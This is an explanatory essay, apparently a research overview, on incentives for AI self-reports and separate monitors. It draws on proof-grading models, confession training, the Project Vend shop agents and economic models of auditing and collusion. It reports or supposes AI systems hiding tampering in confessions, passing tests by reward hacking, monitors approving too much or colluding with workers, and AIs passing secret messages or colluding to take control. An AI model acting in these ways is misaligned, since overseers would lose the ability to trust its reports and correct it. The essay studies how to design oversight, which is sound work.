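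In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) dropped the reward for self-grading when they trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model to write proofs. They largely copied DeepSeek's reward, but raised the weight on the proof's score from 0.76 to 1 and cut the weight on self-grading from 0.24 to 0. To check a proof, two versions of the model each judged it eight times, and the system accepted it only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The system scored 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for gold.

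Some of the system's training examples contained self-evaluations, so its models had seen honest self-grading even though reinforcement learning no longer rewarded it. Still, the result suggests that a developer can reach this level without rewarding a model for grading itself, at least if the developer has enough computation to run a large panel of judges.

Competition points measure the finished proofs, so a model could earn them while giving false reports on its failures. Shao and colleagues report two other results that bear more directly on self-reporting. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. In a second test, it made 32 separate attempts at each of a list of candidate olympiad problems and chose the proof it graded highest. The chosen proofs scored well above the average attempt. The verifier did this scoring, so the result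 shows that the generator had learned to agree with the verifier, and its grades are only as reliable as the verifier's.

### Errors the model doesn't know about

Rewarding honesty can't make a model report an error that it hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they did so intentionally. The method therefore seems better suited to catching shortcuts and overreach than honest mistakes.

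How the developer asks also matters. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models were given only an abstract description of a situation and predicted how they would behave. Their predictions had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04 on average), and they understated their harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general. Models did better when they chose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, but the correlation was still only 0.22. Confessing to errors in a finished answer is easier than predicting behaviour because the model has the answer in front of it, so a developer shouldn't expect a model that confesses well to predict its own failures.

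Training may improve this kind of self-knowledge. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes models that had learned a broad bad habit from a narrow set of examples, such as giving false information in general after training on obvious lies. These models produced no correct self-reports until they were trained in self-reporting, after which some described the general habit ("I give false information") instead of repeating one of the examples. The models evidently had some usable information about their own behaviour that they didn't report when simply asked.

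In a confession, a model also tends to report only what it is asked about. Barak and colleagues contrast this with the chain of thought, where a monitor might find a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. The confession's section on ambiguities and judgement calls helps somewhat. The agent that cleaned up the old branches might have written there that the request didn't specify whether to include the shared server, but only if it had noticed the ambiguity.

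A confession, like any check after the fact, comes too late to prevent harm. In DeepSeekMath-V2 the report is useful earlier, because the generator can grade its proof, find a faulty step, and try again before anyone relies on the result.

### When the judge is wrong

Both methods reward the report for satisfying a judge, which can be wrong. DeepSeekMath-V2 treats a self-grade as accurate if it agrees with the verifier, which scores the proof without reading the generator's analysis. The generator therefore loses reward for honestly reporting an error that the verifier missed. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, a generator that reports the flaw and grades itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims a perfect proof earns 1.

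If the generator can't predict which flaws the verifier will miss, its reward depends on how often the verifier misses them. When its analyses are sound, grading worthless proofs honestly earns more than grading them dishonestly, as long as the verifier catches more than half of them. A similar condition applies to confessions, but a judge can use a confession to locate the error, while DeepSeek's verifier has to find the flaw without help.

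Current models don't always meet that condition. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, then asked other models to judge them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model overall, rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.8% for reasons that matched the experts'. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs, so a generator checked by a verifier like that would have earned more reward by claiming success. The researchers selected proofs that were hard to judge, so error rates on ordinary proofs should be lower.

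DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to address cases where a verifier reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and Kong and colleagues used a similar reward to train their own verifier. Their meta-verifier's task is easier than DeepSeek's because it can compare each analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. It clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on proofs held out of its training. The reward seems to work well when experts supply the reference, but relying on experts makes it expensive to extend to new kinds of work.

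Shao and colleagues avoided that expense in their last two rounds of training by having models label the new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked whether the faults it reported were real. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a perfect score of 1. The researchers found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every analysis missed a flaw, the proof would enter the training data with a perfect score, and the next verifier would learn to accept the flaw.

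Such an error occurred at the 2026 olympiad. Moshkov and colleagues estimated their system's score with its own verifiers and later with a separate jury of models. Both estimates came to about 32 points, two more than the official result. The whole difference came from two problems where both sets of models gave credit for proofs that the human graders considered nearly worthless.

Reports may be even harder to check outside mathematics. In the online discussion of the post by Barak and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that verifying a true admission is easy, but verifying the claim "this is fine" is as hard as checking the work itself. A model could admit a few trivial faults and leave out a serious one. The commenter imagined a subtle case of tampering that the judge had a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model confessed to the tampering, the judge had a 5% chance of misunderstanding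 the explanation and marking it as inaccurate. The judge would therefore accept 95% of true admissions and 99.9% of confessions that left the tampering out, so by the condition for honest confessions, the model would get more reward by leaving it out.

The commenter suggested a large bonus for the most serious fault that a confession accurately reports, to make up for the risk that the judge won't understand it. Barak and colleagues answered that they were working on a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call, and on giving the judge more computation than the model it judges. They added that a model can report that it faced a difficult question without knowing the right answer. A penalty for omissions works only if the judge finds some of them, so it should help most with faults that are already fairly easy to detect. The bonus doesn't depend on the judge finding omissions,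 but it would reward a model for exaggerating its faults unless the judge could tell how serious they were.

Another commenter saw a more modest use for confessions, as bug reports about the training itself. If a model admits that it passed a test by writing code that handles only the two inputs the test tries, the developer can add more inputs so that the hack no longer earns reward for later models trained on that task.

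## What goes wrong when the monitor shares the worker's objectives?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a model's reports about itself can set up a separate monitor. The monitor may have the same incentive as the worker, but that isn't always a problem. Suppose a developer could reward both models for exactly what the user wanted from the branch clean-up, with the old branches gone and everyone's work intact. The worker would lose reward for deleting a colleague's branch, and the monitor would lose reward for allowing it. The monitor could then catch the worker's mistakes even though they share an objective.

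In practice, developers can only reward a stand-in for what the principal wants, such as "tests passed" or "task completed", and every stand-in leaves something out. If the grader checks only that the old branches are gone, the worker loses no reward by also deleting a colleague's work, and neither does a monitor that approves the deletion if the same grader rewards it. The shared objective therefore causes harm when the stand-in is wrong, which is also when the principal most needs a monitor.

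### Approving too much

Suppose the grader gives one point for a finished task, but gives zero if it notices that the worker did damage, which it does one time in ten. A monitor that shares this reward has to rule on a command with a 30% chance of destroying someone's work. If it blocks the command, the task fails and the monitor gets nothing. If it approves, it gets on average

1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97

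Now suppose that, for the principal, the damage is ten times as bad as the finished task is good. Approving the command is then worth

1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2

so the principal would want the monitor to block it. A more capable monitor wouldn't solve this problem. Even if it could tell that the command was certain to do damage, it would still earn 0.9 by approving. The incentive to approve is weaker when the worker can finish the task some other way after a refusal, because the monitor then gives up less by blocking.

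Two AI systems can also share tendencies from their earlier training, even if nobody rewards them for the task at hand. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because Claudius gave discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

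After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

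Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model, and that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots". It suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Both agents may have lacked knowledge of the law, and a shared gap in knowledge can lead agents to make the same error even when their incentives differ.

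The experiment had no control group, and Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during it, so we can't tell from the sales figures how much the manager contributed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the approved requests deserved approval. Stricter instructions eventually corrected some of the manager's faults. Anthropic had more success with an agent that had a clearly separate job, designing merchandise, and with a rule requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

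### Relying on the other checkers

If a developer adds more monitors and rewards them as a team, each monitor may come to rely on the others. Suppose that one careful check adds 0.8 points to the team's reward on average, but the monitor that does it loses 0.3 points because its training penalises long reasoning. A single monitor that receives the whole benefit gains 0.5 points overall by checking carefully. If four monitors split the team's reward equally, each gets only 0.2 points from its own careful check and still loses 0.3. Training would then tend to produce four monitors that skim, even though one careful check would have left the team better off.

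The developer could give every monitor the full team reward instead of a quarter of it, but a monitor that skimmed would still earn reward whenever another one caught the error. The training signal would therefore only weakly reflect how well each monitor had checked. Similarly, a bank's second employee may sign a payment without reading it because the first is usually careful. The developer can avoid the problem by scoring each monitor on its own catches and misses, but has to record each verdict before the monitors see one another's.

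Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, analyses a supervisory AI that measures the output of a team of AI workers. The supervisor measures more accurately when it spends more effort, but effort lowers its payoff. Supervision strengthens the workers' incentives, but it also adds a second layer of incentive problems, because the designer has to reward the supervisor for measuring carefully as well as the workers for their output. These are mathematical results about agents that weigh rewards against effort, and Ray did not test them on trained models.

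### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

A monitor may also soften its reports if its continued use depends on the party it checks. For example, a coding agent might choose which of three reviewer models to call and earn reward when the reviewer approves its work. Training will then make the agent more likely to call the most lenient reviewer. The reviews get worse even though no reviewer has changed. If the developer then retires the reviewers that agents seldom call, only the lenient one will remain.

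Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits of factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors that filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

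Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to the new rules:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
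- A central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

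Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported that 73% of the plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found that 19% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

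The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. For AI monitors, this suggests that a capable checker may perform badly because of its incentives, and that changing those incentives may help more than looking for a better checker. The comparison is limited because an audit firm can adjust to new rules from one job to the next, while a model has to be retrained.

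Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. So better monitoring reduced harm where an honest report had serious consequences, and seems to have done little elsewhere.

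Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Accuracy pay started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself, though the comparison isn't randomized. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, re-checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

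Fixed pay removes an auditor's reason to please the plant, but doesn't give the auditor a reason to measure carefully. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) makes the same point with a model of auditors for AI companies, in which a flat fee has no effect on quality if the government can't tell good audits from bad. In Gujarat, the colleges could re-check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again. The equivalent for an AI monitor is a trusted verdict on a random sample of its decisions, but a second opinion on a large code change is harder to get and less certain than a second chimney reading.

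### Tirole's model of collusion

A Gujarati plant could still have paid its auditor in secret. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied such payments in a model that he published in revised form in 1986. It has three levels:

- The agent does the work. Nobody else can fully observe how much effort the agent makes.
- The supervisor sees evidence about the agent's effort and reports on it, but can hide some of what the evidence shows.
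- The principal sees the report and the outcome, and sets the rewards for both.

Tirole's supervisor corresponds to the monitor, and his agent to the worker. In his example, a factory worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive. If the worker and the engineer cannot secretly pay each other, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can cut the worker's pay for each faulty piece the engineer reports.

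If secret payments are possible, the fixed wage becomes a weakness. Suppose the worker loses 100 for each reported fault. The worker would pay up to 100 for the engineer's silence, and the engineer, who earns nothing extra for reporting, would gain by accepting any amount. To prevent this, the principal has to offer the engineer a bonus that meets the condition

supervisor's extra reward for reporting ≥ what the agent would pay for silence

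A bonus of 60 isn't enough, because any bribe between 60 and 100 leaves both the worker and the monitor better off. With a bonus of 100, the worker can no longer offer enough.

With a larger bonus of 120, the worker and engineer together gain 20 from every reported fault, so the worker could make faulty pieces on purpose and split the profit with the engineer. Even a bonus of exactly 100 fails if the two can make a binding agreement before the work starts. For a small fee, the engineer could promise to pass every bonus on to the worker, who would then lose nothing by working carelessly. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the supervisor is useless and the principal wouldn't hire one.

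That conclusion depends on the principal having no other evidence of quality. If the principal can observe something related to quality, such as customer complaints, basing the engineer's pay partly on it gives the engineer a reason to make the worker take care. The re-checks in Gujarat gave the principal this kind of independent evidence about the auditors.

Tirole expected most secret transfers to be favours rather than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French tobacco monopoly and a public accounting agency and found that foremen usually sided with their employees, so managers struggled to learn what was happening in the workshops. Long relationships make it easier to keep exchanging favours. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and why some civil servants move regularly between posts.

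### What could replace a bribe between AI systems?

A worker can "bribe" a monitor by doing anything that raises the monitor's reward for staying silent. Suppose training penalises a monitor for long checks, and the worker starts to attach confident summaries to its work. If the monitor accepts a summary instead of doing a long check, it avoids the penalty and the worker gets approval. If nobody re-checks the work, training will strengthen both habits, even though the two models never agreed to cooperate.

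The exchange is even more direct when a single model plays both roles. If the developer trains one set of parameters on both the worker's and the monitor's rewards, a lenient review can raise the reward those parameters earn as the worker. DeepSeekMath-V2 reduced this danger by training the verifier on human experts' scores, so that passing a bad proof lowered the verifier's reward. Long-running agents could also trade computing time, tool access, or a favourable review when their roles are reversed.

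Tirole's condition also applies to these cases. The monitor's reward for a correct objection must be at least as large as what it would gain by letting the error through. A developer can't check this from the monitor's reward formula alone, because the gain from silence may come from elsewhere, such as the length penalty or the parameters it shares with the worker.

### Would more capable AIs collude?

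More capable systems might also agree among themselves to collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) argues that developers can prevent this even among superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, observe one another's actions over many rounds, and all know that these conditions hold.

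Developers can change each of these conditions. They can use many critics, any one of which could expose the others, and give them different training histories, roles and objectives. They can limit which systems exchange information. They can use fixed models that treat each problem as new, so that no system can reward another's cooperation later. Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons for these measures anyway, since a varied group of critics finds more faults.

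The number of critics matters in Tirole's factory example. Suppose five engineers inspect the same faulty piece, and the principal pays a bonus of 30 to whoever reports it first. To keep them all quiet, the worker would have to offer each engineer at least 30, or 150 in total, which is more than the 100 the worker would lose if the fault were reported. The group wouldn't profit from making faulty pieces on purpose either, because it would lose 100 to gain 30. With a single engineer, only a bonus of exactly 100 avoids both problems.

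This calculation assumes that the engineers decide independently and can't bind one another to stay silent. Five copies of one model that see the same evidence may all make the same choice, and then the principal gains little from the extra four. Drexler's argument therefore depends on diversity among the models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, think such arrangements would fail. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* they write, "If the AIs get smart enough to matter, they likely collude." They compare the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths and using a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. In Tirole's terms, a principal can outbid a bribe only while it controls the rewards.

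They also doubt that developers could maintain the conditions Drexler describes. A monitor would have to be capable enough to understand the worker's tricks, but not so capable that it became dangerous. Limits on communication might not hold, since AI models can already send each other secret messages even when developers trained them separately. And if people asked AIs with other goals to help build a superintelligence that served humanity, those AIs would have a strong reason to make a deal with each other, because building it would end their chance of taking control.

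Two AIs with different goals may still both do better by sharing the gains than by exposing each other, unless one's gain is exactly the other's loss. But they would need some way to trust each other. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might jointly build a successor that pursues a combination of their goals, or find a way to merge. Either could serve as the binding agreement that the five engineers lacked.

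Drexler replies that his argument doesn't require any limit on intelligence, only conditions that are natural to set up. Much of the disagreement is about what kind of system the monitor would be. A worker has little to offer a monitor that answers one question, keeps no memory and pursues no goal beyond the answer. But if the monitor has lasting goals of its own, the worker may be able to offer it more than the reward for one correct report. Neither side can cite experiments on superintelligent systems, so both rely on game theory and analogy.

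Drexler's conditions are useful for the monitors developers use today, whichever side is right. Anthropic's shop met most of the conditions that make collusion easy, because its two agents ran on the same model, had an open channel between them and dealt with each other constantly. The manager approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency, and the two sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, though they did not plot against their owners. A developer could easily change most of those conditions by choosing a different model as the manager, closing the channel and starting each review without memory of the last.

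## How should a separate monitor be rewarded?

Even when collusion is harder, the monitor still needs a reason to check carefully. Most work is acceptable, so a monitor can usually be right by approving everything, without spending computation on checking. The developer needs to set rewards so that the monitor does better by checking carefully than by approving everything. Those rewards also affect the worker, which has less reason to avoid shortcuts if nobody catches them.

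Economists have studied this problem in law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. A higher chance of conviction and a harsher punishment both make the offence less attractive. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the chance of conviction mattered more, though no prominent theory explained why.

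For an AI worker, a plausible reason is that training adjusts a model only in response to penalties that occur. A penalty of 1 for one shortcut in five averages the same per shortcut as a penalty of 100 for one in 500, but a worker could go through a lot of training without ever receiving the rarer penalty.

Police and inspectors respond to incentives, and Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered two ways to provide them. One is to punish enforcers for misconduct and weak enforcement. The other, which they preferred, "rewards success" (quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*). A developer has the same two options when setting a monitor's incentives.

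### The inspection game

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to a worker and a monitor that learn at the same time. Their model is a version of the inspection game from economics. On each task the worker either does the job properly or takes a shortcut, and the monitor decides whether to audit the result. In the simplest version, an audit always reveals whether the worker took a shortcut.

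The rewards work like this:

- The worker gets its normal reward unless an audit exposes a shortcut, in which case it gets a penalty instead. The "gap" is the difference between the two.
- A shortcut also brings the worker some extra gain, whether or not the monitor catches it. For example, earlier training may have rewarded answers that sound convincing.
- The monitor earns a catch reward for exposing a shortcut and pays a false-alarm penalty for auditing good work.
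- Every audit costs the monitor something, whatever it finds.

If the worker behaves well with probability p, an audit earns the monitor on average

(1 − p) × catch reward − p × false-alarm penalty − audit cost

Not auditing earns nothing. The monitor is therefore indifferent between auditing and not auditing when this expression equals zero, which happens at

p = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

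The worker's side is simpler. If the monitor audits with probability q, a shortcut changes the worker's average reward by the gain minus q times the gap. The worker is indifferent when

q = gain / gap

At equilibrium both conditions hold, and neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. With a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.1 and a false-alarm penalty of 0.5, the worker behaves well 0.9 / 1.5 = 60% of the time. If a shortcut gains the worker 0.2 and the gap is 1, the monitor audits 20% of the work. The table shows what happens when the developer doubles one reward or penalty at a time.

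| | Good behaviour | Auditing | Shortcuts nobody catches, as a share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Gap doubled to 2 | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Catch reward doubled to 2 | 76% | 20% | 19% |
| False-alarm penalty doubled to 1 | 45% | 20% | 44% |

Punishing the worker more harshly doesn't improve its behaviour in the long run, and more shortcuts go undetected. The harsher penalty discourages shortcuts at first, but audits then catch fewer of them and are no longer worthwhile for the monitor. It audits less often, until a shortcut is as attractive as it was before. The worker's behaviour settles at the point where the monitor expects the same reward whether or not it audits, and that point depends only on the monitor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues trace this "paradox of penalties" to earlier work on inspection games.

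A larger reward for catching shortcuts helps because it can make auditing worthwhile even when there are fewer to find. A larger penalty for false alarms has the opposite effect. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* similarly concludes that stronger penalties for police who make wrongful arrests can reduce false positives but increase crime.

People don't follow the formulas exactly. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded more than it predicts. Penalties for the worker may therefore do more good than the table shows.

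### Why the equilibrium is unstable

At the equilibrium, neither side gains or loses by changing its behaviour, so nothing keeps them there. Suppose the worker improves a little and behaves well 70% of the time. The monitor now loses 0.15 per audit on average, so training makes it audit less. Once it audits less than 20% of the work, the worker gains by taking shortcuts, and its behaviour gets worse. When good behaviour has fallen to 50%, the monitor gains 0.15 per audit on average, so training makes it audit more. This cycle can continue indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that, under one common family of learning rules, an equilibrium of this kind can't be both stable and attracting.

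The principal would prefer a worker that always behaves well and a monitor that rarely needs to audit. That isn't an equilibrium, because a worker that nobody audits gains 0.2 from every shortcut. The developer could reward the monitor enough to make audits worthwhile even when the work is good, which would make constant auditing and good behaviour an equilibrium. But the principal would have to pay for auditing everything, which may be too expensive when an audit involves a person or a long debate between models.

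Agarwal and colleagues suggest changing the rewards during training instead. Models learn gradually, so software that tracks both the worker and the monitor may have time to strengthen the monitor's incentive before the worker learns to exploit the lack of monitoring.

### When larger rewards for catches backfire

A larger reward for catching offenders can increase crime, although it looks like an easy improvement in the inspection game. The economist Luciano Andreozzi showed that this can happen if the inspector commits to a rate of inspection first and would-be offenders respond to it, because the inspector can then influence how much crime there is to catch.

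To see how, suppose we add an invented penalty to the example, so that the monitor also loses 0.5 for every shortcut it misses. The worker behaves well if the monitor audits more than 20% of the work and takes shortcuts if the monitor audits less, so the monitor is effectively choosing between auditing slightly more and slightly less than 20%.

| Audit rate | Worker's behaviour | Monitor's average reward if a catch earns 1 | Monitor's average reward if a catch earns 2 |
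|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Always good | −0.126 | −0.126 |
| 19% | Always shortcuts | −0.234 | −0.044 |

When the monitor gets a reward of 1 for each shortcut it catches, it does better by auditing 21% of the work than 19%, and the worker takes no shortcuts. Doubling the reward makes 19% the better choice, because the monitor then earns more by catching shortcuts than by preventing them. At that audit rate, the worker always takes shortcuts.

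This may happen even if the inspector doesn't announce a rate of inspection. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied a long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential criminals. An inspector that looks ahead does as well as one that could commit to a rate. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes a related limit on paying enforcers for detection. Enforcers foresee that strong deterrence would reduce their own income, so even with unlimited funds, the authority can't get them to monitor beyond a certain level, and crime can't fall below a certain rate.

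Whether training would teach an AI monitor to encourage errors probably depends on the period its rewards cover. A monitor that earns a separate score for each item in a fixed batch can't gain by encouraging errors in later batches. The danger is greater if the developer rewards the monitor for the total number of errors it catches over a long period in which the worker is also learning.

Bova et al. found another problem with rewarding catches, using a model of auditors for AI companies. Companies in the model see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to work. A good auditor costs more to run, but companies that face one may behave safely, which leaves it with nothing to catch. If the government mainly pays for catches, the good auditor never recovers its costs, even though it is preventing harm. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed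 something they should have found. This rewards deterrence as well as detection, but it requires someone to look for what auditors missed.

### Training a worker and a monitor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested adaptive rewards on programming problems. The worker and the monitor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model, and were then trained separately, each with its own adapter. The worker could write a program or decline. If it wrote one, the monitor read the problem and the program, then either stayed silent or wrote a single test that a correct program should pass but this one should fail. The benchmark's tests determined whether the program was correct.

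The researchers assigned a value to each outcome from the principal's point of view:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no objection | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, monitor catches it | 0.5 |
| Worker declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, monitor objects | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, monitor misses it | −1.0 |

The two models earned their training rewards from one of eight tables, rather than from these values. The tables differed in how strongly they rewarded declining, catching bugs or avoiding false alarms. After each of 80 rounds, a controller measured the principal's value on other problems and picked the table for the next round. It used Thompson sampling, which picks options with good recent results more often but keeps trying those whose results are still uncertain.

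At the start, 61.9% of the worker's samples on held-out problems were wrong programs. This share fell to 28.6% with adaptive rewards. It ended at 59.8% in a run that kept the default reward table, 60.8% when every reward was zero or one, and 62.2% when the worker trained alone.

A fixed reward can lead a monitor to stop objecting almost entirely, as happened in the run with the default table. In a check about halfway through, the monitor declined to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming more common, which left the monitor too little incentive to keep inspecting. That can't be the whole explanation, since well over half of the samples on held-out problems were still wrong. The table also favoured staying silent. The monitor gained 1 point for a catch, but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a malformed test, and there was no penalty for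 staying silent about a wrong program.

Once the monitor was silent, the worker had no reason to decline a problem it couldn't solve. An uncaught wrong program earned 0.1, the same as declining, and an attempt might be right and earn 1.

The success of the adaptive run is harder to interpret because much of the improvement came from declining. When the researchers prevented the trained worker from declining, 58% of its programs failed, not far below the starting rate. Its choices of what to decline were sensible, because it failed on 86% of the problems it would normally have declined. But the worker had no incentive to decline in two of the baselines, since declining and writing a wrong program both earned zero. In another run, the researchers trained a worker alone with a small reward for declining, and it declined 97.5% of the time. They did not report a worker trained alone with both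 a reward for declining and a penalty for wrong programs, which would have shown more clearly what the monitor added.

The monitor's training seems to have contributed less than the worker's. The researchers saved both models at eight points in training and tried all 64 pairings. Workers from later in training generally scored higher whichever monitor they had. The monitors' average score peaked at round 22 and then fell slightly. The final worker reached 0.213 with the final monitor and 0.176 with the untrained one. The monitor may still have mattered during training by penalizing the worker for wrong programs.

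It is also unclear whether the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, and by the end it rated them almost equally. Switching between tables at random might have worked just as well, but none of the baselines did this. Agarwal and colleagues ran each variant only once, so chance could account for part of the difference.

On 400 contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adaptive worker gave wrong programs for 56.75%, compared with 84% for the run with zero-one rewards. But it also declined far more often and solved fewer problems. By the principal's own values, it did worse than the untrained model. When it could not decline, it failed on 85% of the problems, almost exactly the untrained model's rate, so training had taught it when not to answer but had not made it better at programming on these problems.

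The researchers also let the worker revise its program after seeing the monitor's test. The pair with zero-one rewards repaired 15 programs and broke 4, while the pair with adaptive rewards repaired 10 and broke 13. A reward scheme that makes the worker more careful may not produce the monitor with the most useful objections. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a reasonable-looking fixed reward can fail than that adaptive rewards solve the problem.

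### Planted errors

As a worker improves, its monitor has less to find and less reason to look. A developer can give the monitor a reason to keep looking by planting errors. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

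Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting the money.

Rahman then works out the payments for a similar case, in which an owner occasionally tells a worker secretly to slack off and pays a supervisor for correctly reporting whether the worker did. The supervisor's reward for each kind of correct report is inversely proportional to how often that report is the right one. If a developer plants errors in 10% of items, a correct objection would earn 1 / 0.1 = 10 and a correct approval 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. A monitor that always approves or always objects earns an average of 1 per item, while one that is always right earns 2. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 1 per item.

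For a monitor that makes some mistakes, these payments give an average reward of

1 + share of planted errors caught − false-alarm rate

A monitor that catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly flags 1% of good items would receive a reward of 1.79, compared with 1 for a monitor that never flags anything. Rewarding plain accuracy can favour the silent monitor when errors are rare, and this reward scheme corrects for that. It gives the catch rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, so a developer who cares more about missed errors than false alarms would have to adjust the weights.

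Organisations already use the method. Rahman mentions airport security, where officials superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens. He also mentions Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where people who judge image quality occasionally get an image whose quality is already known.

Planted errors help AI monitors in much the same way. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then rank critiques of the altered code. Since the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small model trained to detect answers that misreport data from a table. The model learned first from a stronger model's examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching verified labels.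 For one version, the researchers automated the planting by using simple rules to insert four types of error into answers, which was faster and cheaper than relying on larger models.

Rahman's scheme has a weakness that AI developers can avoid. If the worker tells the supervisor about the secret instruction, the supervisor can collect the reward without checking the work. A developer can plant an error after the worker has finished, so the worker can't tell the supervisor about it.

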